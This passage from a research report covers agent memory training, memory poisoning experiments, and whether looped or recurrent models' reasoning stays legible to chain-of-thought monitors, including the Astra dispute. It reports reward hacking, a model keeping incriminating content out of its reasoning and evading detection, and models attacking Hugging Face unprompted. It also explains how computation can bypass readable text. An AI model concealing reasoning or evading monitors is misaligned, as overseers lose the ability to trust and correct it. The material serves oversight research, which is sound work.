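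*ReTTT* (2026) combines adjustable weights with written notes. The model uses the notes only when it reflects on its experience, and uses the record and the adjusted weights when it acts. The method resets the notes and weights after each episode, so even here the memory lasts no longer than the task. People can't read what such weights contain, so using them also removes a limit on how long a chain of reasoning can continue unseen.

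### A trained skill or a better filing system

Sun and colleagues want context management to be "a learned cognitive skill rather than an external feature". On this view, training should help even if the store of saved information stays the same, and a better store should do little for a model that hasn't learned to use it. Developers of external memory systems instead rely on software to store and retrieve information. If the store is what matters, an untrained model with a good one should perform nearly as well as a trained model, and original records should be more useful than a model's summaries.

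*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on shopping, programming, web research and machine-learning tasks that exceed the context window. Their method, CAMG-RL, gives the model an ordinary command line and a folder that lasts for the whole task. Each time before its context is replaced, the model has to write a short continuation file, and it may also create any other files. The reward comes from the task, and training applies it to the text of the files as well as to other actions.

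In the table, Mem0 and Letta Code are memory systems added to the untrained model. AgeMem trains the model to use six memory tools, and CompactionRL trains it to write summaries. All figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Method | Average | Programming | Machine learning | Web research | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model with files | 17.4 | 10.9 | 10.2 | 36.7 | 11.6 |
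| Letta Code | 17.8 | 14.8 | 11.7 | 32.0 | 12.6 |
| Mem0 | 19.7 | 14.8 | 10.9 | 37.5 | 15.6 |
| AgeMem | 25.3 | 26.6 | 29.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| CompactionRL | 48.0 | 19.5 | 24.2 | 50.8 | 97.5 |
| CAMG-RL | 54.4 | 26.6 | 38.3 | 55.5 | 97.1 |

Better storage alone added at most 2.3 points to the average, as the first view predicts. In the tests of MEM1, A-MEM helped an untrained model by more than that, but the model still scored far below the trained one. However, the trained models had also practised the tasks. In programming, AgeMem matched CAMG-RL without ever completing the sequence of storing a fact, retrieving it and using it, so the gain there may not come from memory.

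Other tests isolate the effect of memory better. When Luo and colleagues left the responses that wrote to memory out of the policy's training, the average fell to 21.1 per cent. Blanking the trained model's files at the first change of context lowered success by 14.1 points.

The second view is right that the form of the store matters. A model trained with only the continuation file averaged 41.8 per cent, compared with 54.4 per cent for the model that could create files freely. Even before training, the model used file commands more readily than AgeMem's tools, probably because its earlier training data included so much code. With file commands, the share of episodes in which the model chose to save something, look it up and use it rose from 8.0 to 20.9 per cent during training. The model trained on AgeMem's tools tried them in only 53 of 261,941 responses.

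At least for small models, storing files outside the model and training it to use them therefore work better together than either does alone. It is less clear whether larger models need this training, because Luo and colleagues trained no model above 9 billion parameters. They also did not test memory carried from one task to the next. The harness forced the model to save its state before each change of context, so the model did not control this part of its memory management.

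A second model could also have this skill. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes methods such as Memory-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a policy when to add, update or delete entries in a store. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), a separate memory agent follows the acting agent's work and decides when to send it a reminder. The memory agent also has to learn when not to send one, because an unnecessary reminder can do harm.

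### Errors that outlive the step

An error saved to a file can affect every later task because, unlike an error in a chain of thought, it doesn't disappear with the context. *MemDoctor* (2026) measured this effect by planting errors in an agent's memory. False values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 97 per cent of the wrong answers cited the false record. By the end of the conversation, 80 per cent of these values were still in memory. The failure rate rose by 68 points when the false record was the only evidence, but by 10 when other records or saved images still supported the right answer.

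Models also introduce errors when they turn experience into general lessons. In one test in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), an agent that kept rewriting its lessons scored 43.2 per cent. An agent that could only add new lessons scored 50.0, and one that kept the original records of its attempts scored 76.6. In the clearest case, an agent got worse at the problems its lessons came from. The models grouped unrelated experiences and drew rules that were too broad, and each rewrite built on the mistakes of the last. This supports keeping original records in files, where 400,000 tokens take up little space, and using short notes mainly to find passages in those records.

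Deleting a false lesson may not remove the mistake. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) explains that a lesson influences what the agent does, and new lessons are then drawn from the record of those actions. If each false lesson leads to more than one new lesson with the same mistake, the mistake spreads, and copies remain after the original is deleted.

Success is also a poor test of a lesson, because an agent can succeed despite a mistaken belief. The system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) therefore links each lesson to the runs it came from, so that an agent can check the evidence and revise the lesson. A linked lesson can still be wrong, and the agent has to decide when to check it. The system also puts all its lessons into the first message of every task, so the prompt gets longer as lessons accumulate.

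## Can the reasoning of a looping model still be read?

People can read an agent's files and the chain of thought behind each action, but they can't read the vectors that pass from one run of a layer to the next. If a model does more of its work in repeated layers and less in text, its developers still see what it does but see less of how it reaches a decision.

Developers have come to rely on that text. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, for reward hacking during programming tasks. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. They found that monitoring the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone, and that the weaker model could do it. OpenAI's *Evaluating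 chain-of-thought monitorability* also compared monitoring reasoning with monitoring actions in December 2025.

Written reasoning also helps people investigate incidents. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*).

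### Why hard reasoning shows up in text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why chain-of-thought monitoring works. Transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and models have trouble keeping information out of that reasoning even when asked to.

The first reason is architectural. A model has to write tokens to carry out a chain of dependent steps too long for one forward pass. This doesn't apply to tasks that fit into a single pass, and it doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand the text. A 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, with signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, recommended research into monitoring such text but acknowledged that monitoring misses some misbehaviour.

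Korbak also lists four developments that could end this. The reasoning could drift away from legible English, training could put direct or indirect pressure on it, or models could start to reason in vectors, which is the only one of the four that requires a new architecture.

### Counting the steps between readable points

How much a model can do unseen depends on how much computation fits between two tokens. Counting layers measures this only roughly, because an attention layer does more than a simple linear one and new designs make it unclear what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a stricter measure in March 2026.

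They treat a network as a circuit of very simple operations called gates. A gate may combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the longest path from an input to an output. If all independent operations ran at once, the depth would be the time the whole computation took. Depth therefore counts only the steps that have to wait for one another, not the width of the network.

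Some points in the circuit are readable, such as the prompt and each written token. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one readable point to the next, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit excludes huge tables that list the right output for every input. The depth of such a table depends only on the size of the input, and for current transformers it would usually exceed the depth of the network itself, so the limit matters mainly for possible future designs that are far deeper. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of a circuit they can write down, which gives an upper bound.

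The worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The units in a layer work in parallel, so each layer counts only once. Adding four numbers takes two steps, one to add two pairs at the same time and one to add the two sums. After the additions, each hidden unit applies a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | Apply the function | Depth |
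|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |

The total is 9. The same method gives the following bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text.

| Model | Formula | Bound at the longest text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
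| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds between 8 and 20 steps. Each step is a single addition or multiplication, so 11,662 of them amount to far fewer than 11,662 steps of reasoning. The bound also doesn't show how many of these steps a trained model uses.

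Brown-Cohen and colleagues connect the measure with planning. If a widely believed conjecture is true, shallow circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of choosing actions whose results are partly random. If so, it should be hard for a model of limited depth to do much planning within one forward pass, and an agent that plans at length would have to write down some of its planning.

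### How depth grows in other designs

The designs in this report differ in where an unreadable path can go. In an ordinary transformer, it can only go up through the layers until it reaches a token. In a recurrent network, it can also go sideways, because the network passes a state from each token to the next. With continuous thoughts, as in Coconut, it can return from the top layer to the bottom and go through all the layers again.

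Under a rule from Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on controlling AI systems, the depth of a model that loops or uses continuous thoughts is the depth of one round multiplied by the number of rounds. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *D* the width of the vectors, *R* the loop count and *N* the number of continuous thoughts. The last column applies the formulas to a model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens. Its values leave out constant factors, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

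| Design | Depth grows in proportion to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | 1,740 |
| Whole stack looped twice | *R* *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | 3,480 |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* | 1.6 million |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts in a row | *N* *L* (log *T* + log *D*) | 1.7 million |
| Unreadable persistent memory | No limit | – |

Looping twice doubles the depth, while passing a state through the whole text multiplies it by about 900. A looped model with a small, fixed loop count is therefore much closer to an ordinary transformer than to Coconut.

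Persistent memory stored as vectors puts no limit on the depth of unreadable computation, because a stored vector may be the product of any amount of earlier computation, and the next session can continue from it. An agent that keeps its notes as text doesn't have this problem. Redwood counts such an agent's whole run, including summaries and text files, as no deeper than a single forward pass. Its count would be very different for an agent that changes its own weights while it works. How much an overseer can follow therefore also depends on whether the agent stores its memory in files or in weights.

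### Redwood's definition of readable

All these figures depend on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two tests. The first is whether a person can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at that point. The second is what training optimised that point to do. For example, a model that learned its words by imitating human writing will probably use them in roughly the human sense.

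Redwood turns the second test into three conditions. The model must first have learned to produce its outputs at that point by imitating material that people understand, including program code and images. It may not use new symbols whose meaning never came from such material. Developers may not modify it to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal vectors. Backpropagation also must not run through the choice of a token, because it could gradually change what the token means. Ordinary chains of thought meet these conditions, but continuous thoughts don't.

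The resulting measure has a clear practical advantage. A developer can calculate it from the design before training starts, when it is still cheap to choose another one. Redwood's approximation for a standard transformer is

depth = *L* × (4 log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. The 60-layer model in the example comes to 60 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 4,920. Looped twice, it comes to 9,840, exactly the same as an ordinary model with 120 layers. Among open models that write out their reasoning, Redwood found none above 17,000, and it would be surprised if any company's closed model had more than twice that.

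Because it is so simple, the measure ignores most of what happens after the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning could turn a chain of thought into gibberish and the text would still count as readable. Redwood accepts this and recommends tracking depth alongside tests of whether people and monitors can follow the reasoning. It also admits that the definition makes DeepSeek-V4-Pro look deeper than it should, because that model contains long chains of very small operations. Kimi K3, which replaces some attention with a kind of recurrent layer, also comes out deep for its number of layers, but Redwood thinks this result is a reason for some concern.

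### The dispute over Astra

In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that recurrent depth had improved the forthcoming model but would also make less of its reasoning visible. According to the report, OpenAI was limiting its use of the technique to keep the chain of thought readable.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research responded immediately, writing that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He acknowledged that the recurrence seemed limited, but his main fear was that OpenAI or others would extend it until models reasoned almost entirely in vectors. His colleague Buck Shlegeris was concerned that OpenAI could now greatly increase the recurrence. Kahn quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of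 the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Several experts in Kahn's article worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and wrote that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that monitoring was fragile and getting harder, but for reasons that did not depend on architectural changes. TNW (2026) pointed out that people on both sides of the argument had written the 2025 position paper together. Pachocki and Shlegeris both signed it.

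Pachocki's statement limits Astra's depth to twice GPT-4's, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, Astra could run at most 240, for example 60 stored layers looped four times. This limit rules out Huginn's 32 loops over a stack of normal size, as well as long runs of continuous thoughts, if "depth" covers everything between one token and the next. The statement doesn't establish that Astra uses loops, and Raschka still treats the architecture as a rumour. A factor of two is still not negligible, because depth in open models has grown so slowly that Redwood equates a doubling with years of ordinary scaling.

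### OpenAI's own account of the decline

On 3 September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over the contents of its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying system card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI had previously described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor.

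OpenAI qualified this by noting that most of the evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than its predecessor in the company's other tests. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, and inferred that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The range of such tasks has widened, which makes this inference less reassuring.

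Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, published three days later, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes:

1. Models now mix their reasoning with using tools and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions in training, although they try not to reward or punish the reasoning itself.
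2. Models have become better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Better initial training has made models much more capable without any written reasoning.

The first cause matters for the question of where agents come from. OpenAI left the chain of thought unsupervised so that the model would have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Training a model to act and communicate makes it harder to separate the reasoning that developers leave alone from the behaviour they correct. On Pachocki's account, agent training can therefore make reasoning harder to read even in a model with no internal loop.

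The third cause, greater ability without written reasoning, is harder to separate from the architecture because more depth should produce it. Redwood considers the cause of the decline unclear, but finds the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this, because that would require comparing two versions of Astra that differ only in their loops.

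### What Astra can do without writing

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this ability by estimating time horizons on mathematics competition problems that the models had to answer without a chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. It also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than earlier models. A reader could still generally follow the reasoning, but more phrases had no clear meaning.

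Other researchers ran Astra on 37 sets of tasks without written reasoning. It got at least 98 per cent right on ten sets, which left too few hard tasks to show where it fails. The researchers estimated a time horizon of two and a half hours from the 31 sets that asked for a short answer. They then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting between 2 and 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got 19 minutes, with a plausible range from 8 minutes to an hour. Because the lower estimate depends on these assumed failures, the data support a large improvement over GPT-5.5's 3 minutes but don't establish its size.

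The individual results are more informative than the average.

| Task, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following chains of up to ten lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Questions about cause and effect | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles | 1 | 55 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3 | 15 |

Astra's perfect score on chains of lookups could come from repeated layers, which follow chains of facts especially well. But an ordinary network of Astra's size may also be able to do all the lookups in this test, so the score doesn't show which architecture Astra uses. Astra still failed most of the time on puzzles that usually require trying an option and undoing it, such as Sudoku and KenKen.

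Experiments on open models suggested that 1.3 times as many layers double this kind of time horizon, although the researchers had little confidence in the exact number. At that rate, twice the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, so the AISI result is consistent with Pachocki's statement that Astra has at most twice GPT-4's depth. The result doesn't confirm the statement, because AISI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol rather than GPT-4, and repeating a layer probably helps less than adding a new one.

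### Equal depth and the option to add more

Defenders of Astra's reported design argue that only depth matters. A model with 32 layers looped twice performs as many dependent steps between tokens as a model with 64 layers, and nobody objected when companies built deeper models. The looped model may even be easier to monitor, because sharing weights restricts what it can compute. Redwood's measure supports the first part of this argument, since it gives both models the same depth.

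Models of equal depth may not be equally able to reason without writing out their steps. Kohli and colleagues' looped models combined separately learned facts in a single pass, while an ordinary model of equal depth never learned to. The models were small and trained on invented facts, but the result counts against the idea that sharing weights always reduces a model's capacity for unwritten reasoning.

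Critics accept that a shallow loop may be harmless, but they object that it can easily become a deep one. Adding layers to an ordinary model means training a bigger network, which costs more from the start. A developer can do most of a looped model's training with few loops and raise the number later, perhaps with a little more training. Huginn's developers trained it with an average of 32 loops and ran it with 64. A company under commercial pressure could make such a change without announcing it, and outsiders would have no simple way to notice.

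This objection's strength depends on whether adding more loops is worthwhile. Most of the evidence so far suggests that only a few are. Looped models gain little on ordinary text from running more loops than they trained with, each loop delays every token, and Loopie, the largest of the openly described models, uses two. But those experiments stop at 20 billion parameters, and additional loops did help models follow chains of dependent facts. If a design kept improving up to a hundred loops, developers would have a strong incentive to use it, and the old argument that hard reasoning has to pass through text would no longer apply to many tasks.

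Redwood proposes that companies publish the depth of each model, which would meet part of the objection. It considers the maximum depth used in practice the most important figure, but also wants to know how deep a model could feasibly go. OpenAI has said that, beyond some limit it has not specified, it will not accept a further loss of monitoring without new ways to check how a model's alignment carries over to new situations.

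### When later loops feed earlier ones

The calculation for looped models assumes that each loop reads only the keys and values that the same loop stored for earlier tokens. For example, loop 3 of the current token reads only from loop 3 of the tokens before it. Under this assumption, no unreadable path can pass through more loops than a single token gets, however long the text becomes.

Some designs break the rule because storing separate keys and values for every loop takes a lot of memory. Huginn, for example, was also tested with a fixed number of cache slots per token. If the model runs ten loops with five slots, loops 1 to 5 fill the slots and loops 6 to 10 overwrite them. The next token's first loop then reads the first slot, which holds the keys and values from loop 6.

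A result from the sixth loop of one token can thus enter the first loop of the next, pass through five loops, and go back into the first slot for the token after that. Each further token adds five loops to the longest path. After *n* tokens, the path can contain

10 + 5 (*n* − 1)

loops, which is 10 for one token, 505 for a hundred and 5,005 for a thousand. With Huginn's four-layer core, 505 loops amount to 2,020 layer runs in sequence. The model writes a hundred tokens in the meantime, but the path doesn't go through any of them. Huginn's developers noticed the effect and pointed out that sharing the cache makes the computation deeper than the loop count suggests.

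In terms of depth, such a model behaves like a recurrent network. The model would learn to use the path from late loops to early ones only if training made late results useful as input to early loops. But because the path exists, the loop count alone is not enough to calculate the model's depth. The developer would also have to disclose how the loops share their cache.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra shares a cache between loops. Pachocki did not specify whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole response. Brown-Cohen and colleagues include paths between tokens in their definition of depth, so a model with a shared cache could not stay within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth over a long text. If Pachocki meant depth in that sense, his statement rules out a shared cache in Astra.

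### LatentMathBench

The person who raised this possibility for Astra also wrote a test, LatentMathBench. It generates random sequences of simple calculations on four variables, such as *b* = *b* − *d* followed by *d* = *a* + 1, and asks for the final value of one of them. The model must reply with just a number, with no reasoning. Each line depends on earlier ones, and the lines appear in the order they must be calculated, so a model with a path from token to token could update the values as it reads. An ordinary transformer has to fit the whole chain of dependent calculations into its layers or find a shortcut.

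In the first version, Astra's accuracy fell to 50% at about four times as many steps as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the next-best OpenAI model, and seven times as many as for GPT-4. The author then found that Astra could predict the outcome of some long but simple sequences without carrying out every step. Multiplication and division make this possible because some results are much more likely than others. For example, dividing one small whole number by another and dropping the remainder often gives 0 or 1.

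The author therefore added two versions without those operations. One only swaps the values of variables. The other uses addition, subtraction and exclusive or (an operation on binary digits), all of which can produce any value. Every model scored lower, but Astra still managed about three times as many steps as any other.

This is an informal test by one person, published online without review. It covers only OpenAI's models, because Anthropic's service blocked the requests. Even a reliable threefold lead could come from more layers, more loops, a shared cache or better training in mental arithmetic. The corrected version may also contain shortcuts that nobody has found. The test does show that little can be inferred from a statement about a model's depth about how many steps the model can carry out unseen.

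### Reading the state after each loop

A looped model's predictions between loops may substitute for some of the text it no longer has to write. Ouro can make a prediction after every loop. Huginn was trained with random loop counts, so its closing layers must also be able to turn the state into a token after almost any number of loops. An overseer could record these predictions without feeding them back to the model.

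Informal experiments suggest that the recordings make some sense. Decoding Huginn's intermediate states produced meaningful tokens. In a trial with the larger Ouro model, the prediction was the same after every loop for more than 95 per cent of tokens. A monitor could therefore concentrate on the few tokens where extra loops visibly changed the prediction, though many of these changes affected only the phrasing.

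In this respect, a looped model could be easier to inspect than an ordinary model of the same depth, whose middle layers never have to produce a finished prediction. For oversight, though, the better comparison is with a model that has to write its steps down, and the decoded states are less useful than those written steps. Each state decodes to a candidate for the next token, with no explanation of why the model produced it. If the prediction changes from one name to another between the second and third loops, the decoded states show the change but not the reason for it.

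In a chain of thought, a necessary step has to be in the text in some form, but Huginn passes the whole vector to the next loop, not just the decoded token. At 16 bits per number, that vector holds about 84,000 bits, compared with fewer than 20 for a single token. The model can therefore pass on a great deal that has no effect on the predicted token, and nothing in its training requires the important part to be visible in that token.

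Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors with direct access to the network's internal vectors. Developers could also train a model to translate its states into fuller descriptions. Redwood would not count such descriptions as a readable point if training had strongly optimised them to encode the vectors, because the words could then lose their ordinary meaning.
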